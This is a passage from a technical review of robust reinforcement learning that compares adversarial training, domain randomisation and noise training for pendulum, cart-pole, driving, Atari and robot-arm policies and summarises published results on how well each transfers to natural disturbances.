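| Task | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
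| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL therefore hardly reduced ordinary performance, and improved it by 7% to 8% on two tasks. Pinto and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the finished policies. The RARL policies kept more of their reward than the others, as expected, since they had been trained against similar adversaries.

The tests with changed mass and friction are better evidence of transfer, because neither had varied in training. When the researchers changed the torso's mass or the ground's friction, the ordinary policies lost much of their reward and the RARL policies lost less. On the hopper and the cheetah, RARL also did better for most combinations of mass and friction.

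These results show that training against forces chosen by an adversary can help with natural changes. The experiments included no policy trained under random forces of the same size, so it is unclear whether the adversary was necessary.

### Chosen noise and random noise

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, made that comparison. Their method, ARPL, does not train a second network. At randomly selected steps, it disturbs the state in the direction that most increases the size of the policy's own command:

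$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\nabla_s\,\|\mu(s)\|^2,$$

where $\mu(s)$ is now the average command in state $s$ and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. The reasoning is that larger commands tend to destabilise the robot. For comparison, a second group of policies trained with disturbances drawn at random from the range between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. Both groups started without disturbances and met them more often as training went on, up to one step in ten.

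On the inverted pendulum, the policy trained on adversarial disturbances withstood random ones at every frequency tested, while the policy trained on random disturbances performed worse as they became more frequent. Under adversarial disturbances, the adversarially trained policy did best at the frequencies used in its training, but the randomly trained policy did better at higher ones.

This is direct evidence that protection can carry over from chosen to random disturbances, but it has two weaknesses. The random disturbances were on average only half as large as the chosen ones, so part of the advantage may come from training with larger disturbances. Mandlekar and colleagues also trained 15 policies of each kind and compared only those with the best learning curves, because their method often produced poor policies. An engineer who trained a single policy might therefore not get the same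 result.

The advantage of adversarial training was less clear for changes in the physics. Policies trained with random changes to mass and friction coped much better than ordinary policies, as did those trained with adversarially chosen changes. The adversarially trained policies generally scored higher of the two, but Mandlekar and colleagues could not tell whether choosing the changes had helped substantially.

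They suspected that robust policies succeed by acting gently. A controller that already needs nearly all its strength to stay stable has little left for an unexpected change. On the pendulum, the mean squared command fell from 1.413 for the ordinary policy to 0.028 after random training and 0.015 after adversarial training. But on the hopper it rose from 2.152 to 2.637 after random training and 4.608 after adversarial training, so gentle control cannot be the general explanation.

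### Protection that stays at one entry point

The forces in RARL act on the body, as friction and weight do. When an adversary can change only the motor commands, its attacks resemble fewer natural changes. In *safe-control-gym*, a simulation suite for comparing controllers, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) used RAP to train a cart-pole policy against such adversaries. RAP extends RARL by training a population of adversaries and drawing from it, so that the policy cannot specialise in resisting one. The policy withstood random noise in its commands but coped less well with a changed pole length. An ordinary PPO policy improved when its training included poles of different lengths.

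A longer pole changes how the system responds at every moment, and the change depends on how the pole is moving. Altered commands can reproduce only a few of these effects, because they reach the pole only through the cart. Adding adversaries does not help if they all act through the same input.

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues measured this pattern on the cart-pole in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022). The domain-randomised policy trained with varying masses and with poles from a fifth to six times the normal length. RARL's adversary tapped the pole, and RAP's adversaries altered the commands. The table gives the root-mean-square error, so lower is better. Ordinary PPO has two values where the researchers trained and tested it separately for each set of experiments.

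| Test | Ordinary PPO | Domain randomisation | RARL | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.28 | 2.98 | 0.21 |
| Length and masses × 1.5 | 17.3 / 17.6 | 0.18 | 5.79 | 16.9 |
| Random taps on the pole | 20.6 / 20.1 | 1.51 | 8.08 | 19.6 |
| Strong noise in commands | 0.26 | not tested | 2.28 | 0.26 |

RARL reduced the error under changed physics by about two thirds, although it was trained only against disturbing forces. RAP reduced it by 4%. Even under noise in the commands, where RAP should have an advantage, it did no better than ordinary PPO, which already performed almost perfectly.

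Domain randomisation did best in both tests that ordinary PPO failed. It had an advantage in the test with changed length and masses, because its training had included such poles. But its training had not included taps, and its error under them was still less than a fifth of RARL's. Training on one kind of natural change can therefore protect against another, at least on a system as simple as this one.

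That advantage did not extend to a harder task, flying a simulated quadrotor in a circle. The domain-randomised policy never learned to follow the path as accurately as ordinary PPO did, and it had a clear advantage only when the drone was unusually light. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the randomisation ranges were hard to tune for this task. RARL and RAP outperformed PPO on the kind of disturbance each had trained against.

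Some methods let the adversary change only the motor commands, because motor wear and tampering both take effect there. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier forms of this action-robust training. In one, the adversary's command has a fixed probability of replacing the policy's. In the other, the motors always execute a mixture of the two commands.

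Nie and colleagues themselves do without a trained adversary. Their algorithm learns a pessimistic estimate $Q_{\text{adv}}$ of future reward, which assumes that every later command will be wrong in the most harmful way:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(s')}\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\Big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the policy's next command and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed in that command. They prove that repeated updates converge to the policy's value against its best possible adversary. Training then improves a weighted combination of this worst-case estimate and the ordinary one, and the weight lets a designer trade worst-case protection for normal performance. However, the guarantee covers only errors in commands, and making a robot heavier may not have the same effect as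 slightly changing its commands.

### Ordinary policies that did just as well

In their main experiments, Glossop and colleagues compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and SAC, with RARL and RAP on the cart-pole. They disturbed the readings, the commands or the pole, using white noise, a sudden lasting step, a two-step impulse and two kinds of repeating wave. They increased each disturbance until every policy failed and averaged the results over 25 runs.

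The adversarially trained policies had no consistent advantage. RAP did best under white noise in the commands, but PPO did best under strong noise in the readings. PPO also kept nearly its full score under a constant error of up to 5 newtons in the commands. RARL did slightly better than the others when the force on the pole suddenly increased and stayed high. Under a sawtooth wave in the commands, RARL and RAP failed more often than the ordinary policies.

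Small differences in these scores mean little because the researchers divided each run's reward by the number of steps it lasted. A policy that balances well for 20 steps and then falls can therefore score almost as much as one that balances for all 250. Glossop (2022) notes in a blog post on the same experiments, *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, that SAC sometimes scored higher because it failed quickly.

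Glossop and colleagues also concluded that disturbed readings and disturbed dynamics did more harm than disturbed commands. For readings, this result depends on the ranges tested, because sensor error in radians and force in newtons have no common scale. Commands and dynamics are easier to compare because both disturbances were forces. A force on the cart acts in the same place as the controller, so the policy can cancel it at the next step, while a force at the top of the pole tilts the pole directly.

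The duration of a disturbance also mattered. A two-step error in the readings had little effect even when it was very large, but repeated waves in the readings soon brought every policy's score close to zero. As in the linear loop, feedback can correct a brief error, but a persistent one keeps moving the system in the wrong direction.

Training with random disturbances did not always help either. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP with different amounts of white noise, and policies trained without noise did best in almost every test, including tests with noise. Adding noise to the readings during training reduced the score to almost nothing. Doubling PPO's training time did not solve the problem for noise in the dynamics. These policies failed because they learned the task badly, not because of poor transfer, since the disturbances were of the same kind in training and testing.

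### A driving policy trained on false readings

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer with a different entry point for the attack, the policy's input readings. A simulated car has to turn left across oncoming traffic. The policy controls the car's acceleration using its speed and heading and the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles. At each step, the adversary chooses a target acceleration, and a search then finds the small change in the readings that brings the policy's output closest to that target.

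As in the successful ANYmal attack, the adversary is rewarded for causing a failure, here a collision, rather than for lowering the policy's reward. The table shows the share of turns completed without a collision for each limit on how much any reading can be changed.

| Policy | No attack | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| SAC | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% |
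| DARRL | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| IGCARL | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

DARRL, an earlier method, trains against attacks one step at a time. IGCARL, the new method from Fan and colleagues, trains against an adversary that plans over many steps. IGCARL's turn completion rate was 19 percentage points higher than DARRL's under the strongest attack. Under the weakest attack, ordinary SAC did at least as well as either method.

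The researchers then replaced the attack with random noise and measured how much it changed each policy's acceleration output. IGCARL's output never changed by more than 0.15, while DARRL's sometimes changed by more than 0.2. Fan and colleagues conclude that DARRL's protection against attacks does not carry over well to random noise.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Both policies had trained against attacks, so the difference between them does not show that such training made either worse under noise than an ordinary policy. Fan and colleagues expected the larger deviations to cause an uncomfortable ride rather than serious harm, and they did not count collisions in this test. The random errors were also smaller than the attacks. With about 20 readings, an attack that changes each by 0.05 has a total length of $0.05\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22, while the random errors had a total length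 of at most 0.05.

IGCARL's training penalises the policy for choosing a different acceleration when its readings are false. This makes the policy less sensitive to false readings, which should help against both kinds of error. But low sensitivity to small errors is not enough. Among the other policies, one trained with TD3 changed its actions least when the researchers slightly altered its readings, yet it completed only 5% of its turns under the strongest attack. Even without an attack, it completed only 74%.

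### When the adversary is too strong

Training against a strong adversary can increase a controller's error when there is no disturbance. RARL's undisturbed error was 2.98, compared with 0.22 for ordinary PPO. Glossop and colleagues varied the adversary's strength and found no setting that avoided this increase. At 0.01, the weakest, the undisturbed error was 0.53, but RARL gave no protection against changed physics. At 0.5, which produced the 2.98 error, it gave substantial protection. At 1.0, the undisturbed error rose to 6.85 and the protection was slightly weaker than at 0.5.

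A strong adversary can prevent learning altogether. If every run ends in an early fall, small improvements in the policy don't change the reward, so the algorithm can't detect them. A somewhat weaker adversary may teach the policy to avoid anything risky. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a small grid world in which the route to the goal passes dangerous squares. A standard worst-case method that allows for large changes in the dynamics avoids the route and never reaches the goal. Such a policy may be right if these changes are likely, but it is useless if they almost never happen.

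The method's remedy is to let the strength of the attack depend on the situation. A robot on a wide floor can recover from badly distorted readings, while on a narrow bridge the same distortion leaves it no chance. Let $Q_{\text{normal}}$ be the best return achievable from the present state without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable under the strongest attack. An attack is allowed only if a policy adapted to it could still achieve

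$$Q_{\text{attack}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}} - Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

If the two returns are 1,000 and 200 and $\alpha$ is 0.6, a return of at least 680 must remain achievable. Since nobody knows the best adapted policy, the algorithm substitutes a slowly updated copy of the policy in training. A second network estimates the copy's return under 40 attack strengths, and the algorithm finds the strongest attack that meets the condition. It then draws the training strength at random, usually below that level, so the policy trains on a range of errors and occasionally faces a stronger attack.

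In experiments with false readings on HalfCheetah, policies trained at one fixed attack strength did well at that strength, but not at much higher or lower ones. This matters for transfer because everyday sensor errors are usually smaller than the attacks used in training. Drawing the strength at random gave broader protection, and the reward-preserving method with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better still, both with and without attacks. The results are averages over only three training runs per setting. The experiments did not include random noise, pushes or changed masses, so the method's value against natural disturbances is still unknown.

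### Making the adversary pay for force

*Taming the Adversary* (2026) limits the adversary in a simpler way and tests the result on natural changes. The adversary tries to maximise the ratio between the policy's cost and the force used to cause it:

$$J = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k \|w_k\|^2\big]},$$

where $c$ is the cost at each step and $w$ is the force. Training works with the logarithm of this ratio. If a change in the attack increases the squared force by 10%, the adversary gains only if the cost rises by more than 10%. In a linear loop that starts at rest, doubling every force quadruples both the cost and the squared force, so the adversary gains nothing by pushing harder. It can improve only by finding a more harmful pattern. The policy itself still minimises its ordinary cost.

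Taken literally, the ratio would reward an adversary for using almost no force, because even an undisturbed pendulum has some cost. The algorithm adds 1 to the terms it divides by, which removes this incentive if the cost rises steeply enough with force. Whether it does depends partly on the units of force. The method has no explicit penalty to tune, but the added 1 has part of the same effect.

The experiments compared seven training methods on a single pendulum and a double pendulum, with 20 policies for each. All of them used DDPG, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. The tests removed every adversary and either applied a constant sideways force or changed the masses. The table gives the average cost on the single pendulum.

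| Training | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Worst change of mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Commands sometimes replaced | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Commands always mixed | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

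Training with random masses gave the lowest cost when the masses changed and the highest under a constant force. The benefit of domain randomisation therefore did not carry over from changes in physics to an applied force here, although it had done so for random taps on the cart-pole. The new method was not best in any column, and its differences from the best rival were not statistically clear. Ordinary training did nearly as well as RARL under the constant force, so training against an adversary has little room to improve on it in this task.

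The double pendulum is harder to balance, and a fall ends the run with a penalty. There the new method did much better.

| Test | Ratio method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| Constant force of 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| Constant force of 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| Constant force of 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |
| Average over nine mass settings | 0.89 | 1.28 (random forces) |

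With a force of 4, the new policies fell in 8% of runs, while policies from ordinary training, domain randomisation, RARL and the two action-robust methods fell in 54% to 100%. Most of the advantage disappeared at a force of 6, which was beyond the adversary's limit of 5 in training.

The policies trained with random forces are the most informative comparison, because those forces acted on the same part of the pendulum as the adversary's. The random forces changed independently at every step and largely cancelled out, whereas the test force was constant and an adversary can choose to push persistently. Training against the adversary may therefore have helped because its pushes were persistent, and training with random gusts that last many steps might achieve much of the same benefit.

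Part of the gain also comes from the new policies balancing better in general, which makes them better able to withstand a push. Without disturbances, their cost was about a thirtieth of the ordinary policies' cost, so ordinary training had not mastered the task in the 100,000 steps allowed.

When the links' masses were changed, the advantage over random forces was within the variation between training runs. The new method had the lowest cost in eight of the nine mass settings. In the ninth, where the lower link had half its normal mass and the upper link twice, its cost rose to 6.17, compared with 1.65 for policies trained with occasionally replaced commands.

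## Game-playing policies that act on images: noise, brightness and crafted pixels

Games from the Atari 2600, an old video console, are a standard test for reinforcement learning. A policy that plays them typically receives the last four screens as greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels and responds with one of at most 18 joystick moves. Its input is 28,224 numbers, compared with the handful that a pendulum controller receives at each step. For a single decision, the policy is an image classifier that sorts screens into moves, so mathematical results about image classifiers apply to it. Errors can add up over time, as they do when an attacker exploits a linear control loop, but thousands of tiny errors can also add up within one frame.

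### How far a random change has to go

An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in $d$-dimensional space. Somewhere in that space, a boundary separates the screens on which the policy moves left from those on which it moves right. Suppose that this boundary is flat and lies at a distance $r$ from the current screen. An attacker who knows the policy can go straight towards it, with a change of length $r$. If $n$ is the direction straight to the boundary, a change in some other direction $v$ reaches it only at the length

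$$t = \frac{r}{|v\cdot n|},$$

where $v$ and $n$ both have length one. The squares of the $d$ components of $v$ add up to one, so a random $v$ has an average squared component of $1/d$ along $n$, and $|v\cdot n|$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. A random change therefore has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the attacker's. For the Atari screens, $\sqrt d$ is 168.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the rule also holds for curved boundaries if they are nearly flat. For a single random direction, their proof requires a radius of curvature at least $5d$ times the distance $r$. They also showed that an attacker who can freely combine $m$ randomly drawn directions, but use no others, needs a change of length $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$. An attacker who controls 1% of the directions can therefore succeed with a change ten times the minimum.

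Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four image networks, for attackers who could use between a hundredth and a quarter of the directions. In every case, the average perturbation needed was at most 10% longer than predicted. They did not test single random directions, for which the flatness condition is hardest to meet.

### From an error rate in noise to the nearest mistake

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to connect two measurements: how often a classifier fails in random noise, and how small a chosen change can make it fail. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points towards it matters. That part is also Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image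 has. The noise causes a mistake when this part exceeds the distance $D$ to the boundary, so the error rate is

$$\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Solving for the distance gives

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33 and the nearest mistake is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$, which is 5.54 for a small colour image with 3,072 values. So if random noise causes a mistake only once in a hundred tries, a chosen change 24 times shorter causes one every time. In an image with only three values, the noise would typically have a length of 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest mistake. The number of pixels is enough to explain the large gap, without assuming anything peculiar to neural networks.

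Under these assumptions, a random test predicts the result of an attack. For any one image and noise level, a lower error rate means that the nearest mistake is farther away, so both tests would rank classifiers in the same order. The two tests could rank linear control loops differently because the loops differed in both recovery and sensitivity, but here both results depend only on $D$.

The prediction is hard to use when errors are rare. Doubling the distance to the nearest mistake from 0.23 to 0.47 lowers the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. Stronger noise avoids this problem by making errors more frequent. If the nearest mistake is at a distance of 1, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ would cause an error about once in $10^{23}$ tries, while noise with $\sigma = 0.4$ would cause one in about six of every thousand tries.

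### How closely real networks follow the formula

Ford and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on the larger ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest misclassified input. For most images, the distance to that input was close to what the formula predicts from the noise level. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction, and its errors were further away than predicted.

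Individual images can differ a lot from the average. For a picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle" at $\sigma = 0.08$, which implies that an image misclassified as a poodle lies at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189. But an attack that could produce any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance.

If noise causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of a mistake. This holds for a region of mistakes of any shape, even if its boundary is not flat. It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how tightly a region of given probability can be enclosed. Frequent errors in noise therefore guarantee that small attacks on noisy images exist, but a low error rate in noise does not rule out a nearby mistake.

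Testing with noise can still reveal that a defence does not work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had seemed to stop attacks but had only prevented the usual search method from finding them. None of these defences improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

Training on noise can also protect against attacks, at least when data is plentiful. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network on 66 million computer-drawn images to decide whether a curve crossed itself. It was right 98.75% of the time, but a barely visible attack reduced this to 12.86%. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images removed about 90% of the errors the attack caused. Training on noise is harder with photographs. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained in strong noise classified 99.9% of its noisy training images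 correctly but only 77.5% of new ones.

### Fog and contrast after adversarial training

Cameras produce natural changes other than random pixel noise, so Ford and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on common image corruptions, each at five levels of severity. The table gives average accuracy.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise ($\sigma = 0.1$) |
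|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training raised the average by almost five points, mostly through gains on noise and some kinds of blur, but it made the network much worse on fog and contrast. In the densest fog, accuracy fell from 77% to 44%. Training on random noise had the same side effect, and at the most severe contrast setting it did more harm than adversarial training. The loss therefore occurs even when no adversary chose the training disturbances. Both methods prepare a network for small, separate changes to pixels, while fog changes the whole picture at once.

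A network for handwritten digits did not follow the pattern. Adversarial training made it resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes, but its accuracy under random noise that blackened pixels fell from 81.4% to 27.5%. The network had apparently learned to turn each pixel pure black or white, which cancels small changes but makes the decision boundaries far from flat.

These results concern single images. A game-playing policy can often recover from a rare wrong move, but an attacker who can change every frame can cause a wrong move at every decision.

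### Slightly altered screens in five Atari games

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared crafted and natural changes on ordinary Atari policies. The crafted changes came from Carlini and Wagner's standard attack, which looks for the smallest change to a screen that makes the policy prefer another move. The natural changes altered brightness and contrast, blurred the screen, rotated it, shifted it, tilted its perspective or added compression artefacts. They can be computed without any information about the policy.

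Korkmaz measured damage as the share of the possible loss,

$$I = \frac{\text{normal score} - \text{score with the change}}{\text{normal score} - \text{lowest possible score}},$$

and averaged it over ten runs. In the table, the rotation column also gives the angle and the shift column the number of pixels in each direction.

| Game | Crafted pixels | Brightness and contrast | Blur | Rotation | Shift |
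|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 98% | 97% | 98% | 100% (1.4°) | 99% (1, 1) |
| JamesBond | 45% | 91% | 64% | 64% (1.6°) | 87% (0, 1) |
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% (3°) | 100% (2, 1) |
| Riverraid | 93% | 95% | 95% | 94% (1.8°) | 94% (1, 2) |
| TimePilot | 57% | 66% | 59% | 58% (5°) | 62% (2, 2) |

In JamesBond, the policy scored 70 points when the picture was shifted by one pixel and 285 under the crafted attack. A camera knocked slightly out of line could produce similar changes without an attacker.

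This is consistent with the $\sqrt d$ rule, which applies to random directions. A shift moves every edge together, and a brightness change alters every pixel in a coordinated way. Such changes can be large when measured pixel by pixel, even if a person barely notices them. They also last for the whole game, like the error of a slipped tilt sensor.

Korkmaz compared the changes using a measure of visual similarity designed to match human judgement. In 27 of the 30 combinations of game and natural change, the naturally altered screen was closer to the original than the attacked screen was. But the comparison puts the attack at a disadvantage, because the attack minimises a distance in pixel values, not this measure. The attack also looks for the nearest wrong move rather than the most harmful one, so its weak result in JamesBond may be due more to the attack than to the policy. In Pong and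 BankHeist, almost every change destroyed the score, so we cannot tell which kind is worse in those games.

A more serious problem is that Korkmaz set the severity of the natural changes separately for each game. Choosing the angle or brightness that ruins a particular game is a mild form of adversarial selection. Some of the changes were also large. In Riverraid, the program multiplied every pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275, which turns everything below about 115 black on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The experiment shows that damaging natural changes are easy to find, but not how often a camera would produce one.

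### Adversarially trained policies and a change in brightness

Korkmaz then tested two methods that train Atari policies to resist crafted pixels. Both build on a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward from taking move $a$ on screen $s$. Both usually allow each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range, which is one step of brightness.

SA-DDQN, short for State-Adversarial Double Deep Q-Network, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. If $a^*$ is the best move on the true screen and $B(s)$ contains every screen within the allowed change, the penalty is

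$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\}.$$

The penalty stops falling once $a^*$ leads every other move by at least $c$, even on the worst screen in the set. RADIAL instead passes the possible range of each pixel through the network layer by layer to calculate the highest and lowest value each move could have under the allowed changes. Training then penalises overlaps between the ranges of good and bad moves.

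At the severities used in the five-game experiment, RADIAL and SA-DDQN made little difference, except that SA-DDQN withstood blur in BankHeist. In BankHeist and Pong, every natural change caused at least 96% of the possible loss for the ordinary policies and at least 90% for RADIAL. For SA-DDQN, every change except blur caused at least 88%. Blur caused 81% in Pong but only 0.3% in BankHeist, where the ordinary policy's loss was 98%.

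These severities already ruined the performance of ordinary policies, so they could not show whether adversarial training had made policies more vulnerable. Korkmaz therefore varied the severity. Adding a constant between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel eliminated nearly all of the adversarially trained policy's performance but barely affected the ordinary policy. The adversarially trained policies also did worse than ordinary ones over wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression.

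A brightness change of 3.1 steps is three times the change the training allowed for, so the failure does not contradict the guarantee SA-DDQN aims for. But the ordinary policy coped with the change, even though it had no protection against it either. In this experiment, ordinary training had produced some tolerance to a natural disturbance, and training against an attack appears to have removed it. On the physical control tasks, by contrast, adversarial training had often helped with changed masses and friction.

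### Broad patterns and fine patterns

Korkmaz explains the loss in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly across the screen to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. Overall brightness is one of the broad patterns. Training that removes a policy's sensitivity to fine patterns may leave it more dependent on broad ones.

Part of the evidence comes from an earlier study, Korkmaz (2021), *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, of the smallest changes that alter a policy's move in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. For each frequency $f$, Korkmaz added up the strength of the waves in the change,

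$$E(f) = \sum_{\max(u,v)=f} |F(u,v)|^2,$$

where $F(u,v)$ is the strength of the wave with frequencies $u$ and $v$ along the two sides of the screen. For SA-DDQN policies, the successful changes contained more broad patterns and fewer fine ones than for ordinary policies. They also stayed within the 1/255 limit, so the method had not closed off all the attacks it was meant to stop.

The frequency explanation fits several results. Blur removes fine patterns, so a policy that no longer relies on them should lose little performance, and SA-DDQN lost little in BankHeist. Ford and colleagues, working with different networks on a different task, also found that adversarial training helped a photograph classifier with several kinds of blur and hurt it in fog and low contrast. But compression also removes fine patterns, and the adversarially trained policies did worse than ordinary ones over a range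 of compression severities, which frequency alone cannot explain. A stronger test would be to train policies against crafted changes made only of broad patterns and see whether they regained their tolerance of brightness changes.

The 2021 study also set single pixels to zero and measured how much value the policy lost from the move it then chose. In Pong, the ordinary policy's sensitivity was as spread out as if about 2,500 of the 7,056 pixels mattered equally, and SA-DDQN's as if about four did. These figures don't measure how large the sensitivity was. In Freeway, the adversarially trained policy's sensitive pixels formed a grid with no apparent relation to the player's route.

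Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that adversarially trained policies have different unstable directions from standard ones, and that their instability fluctuates more over time. Together, these results suggest that adversarial training moved the Atari policies' weaknesses instead of removing them. Korkmaz (2024), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe*, again reports that standard policies withstand natural changes better than adversarially trained ones. All four papers have the same author, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

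### Misplaced onions in a cooking game

RADIAL looks better in an experiment by other researchers. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) used Overcooked, a game in which a policy controls two cooks who make and serve soup. Before each game, a program changed the kitchen in up to three small ways, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. It made these changes either in random places or where they would most disturb the policy. The table gives scores averaged over six kitchens.

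| Training | Normal kitchen | Random objects | Chosen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra training time | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

RADIAL had been trained against small numerical changes to its input, not misplaced objects. It still beat ordinary training in four of the six kitchens with random objects and five of the six with chosen ones, though it lost a third of the normal score. This contradicts the idea that adversarial training always makes a policy more fragile under natural changes. It does not test the brightness result, because these policies receive a list of what is in the kitchen, not an image.

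Training in altered kitchens helped much more than RADIAL did. The policies with varied starting kitchens were trained on a mixture of random and chosen object placements. BAT, Wang and Liu's method, used the same mixture but first taught the policy to keep acting sensibly in an altered kitchen, since a policy that never serves soup earns no reward to learn from. Because the training mixed the two kinds of placement, we cannot tell from the experiment whether training on one protects against the other.

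### Robot arms that act on camera images

Recent work on image-based control has moved from games to vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In February 2026, *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* said the effect of image corruption on these policies had still not been measured systematically.

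Later measurements show that the effect depends heavily on the kind of corruption and the task. *StableVLA* (2026) reports results on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. On the long tasks, success was 93.2% with clean images and 89.4% under the strongest brightness change, but 3.4% under the strongest Gaussian noise and 0.4% under the strongest Gaussian blur. On tasks that involved handling different objects, success under the same noise was 83.0%.

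*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether worst-case training helps against natural disturbances. It compared several ways of further training a robot policy called $\pi_0$. One version was trained on randomly selected disturbances of its images and instructions. Another was trained only with small errors in its movements, optimised to increase its training loss. The RobustVLA method combined these movement errors with optimised pixel changes and a program that favoured whichever natural input disturbance currently did most harm. The table gives success rates on LIBERO.

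| Disturbance | Original $\pi_0$ | Random inputs | Worst-case movements only | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Image noise | 51.4% | 64.1% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 40.8% | 93.8% |
| Colour changes | 61.7% | 54.0% | 53.9% | 69.5% |
| Image rotation | 73.3% | 85.9% | 64.1% | 94.4% |
| Image shift | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 92.7% |
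| Lighting | 94.3% | 89.0% | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| Outside force | 37.1% | 31.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Average of 17 disturbances | 62.6% | 61.8% | 64.8% | 76.6% |

Training against worst-case movements doubled the policy's success rate when the image had dead pixels, even though the training had not altered any pixels. But it made the policy perform worse when the image shifted, rotated or changed colour. Similarly, in the Atari results, protection against one disturbance came with worse performance under others.

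RobustVLA avoided those losses, probably because the program that picked the most harmful input could choose from the natural disturbances themselves. Most of its gains were therefore on disturbances it had trained on. The outside force is a fairer test of transfer because it did not occur in training, and there the gain was under four points. Without the program, the average fell from 76.6% to 69.3%, so choosing disturbances for their harm helped even when the goal was to withstand natural ones.

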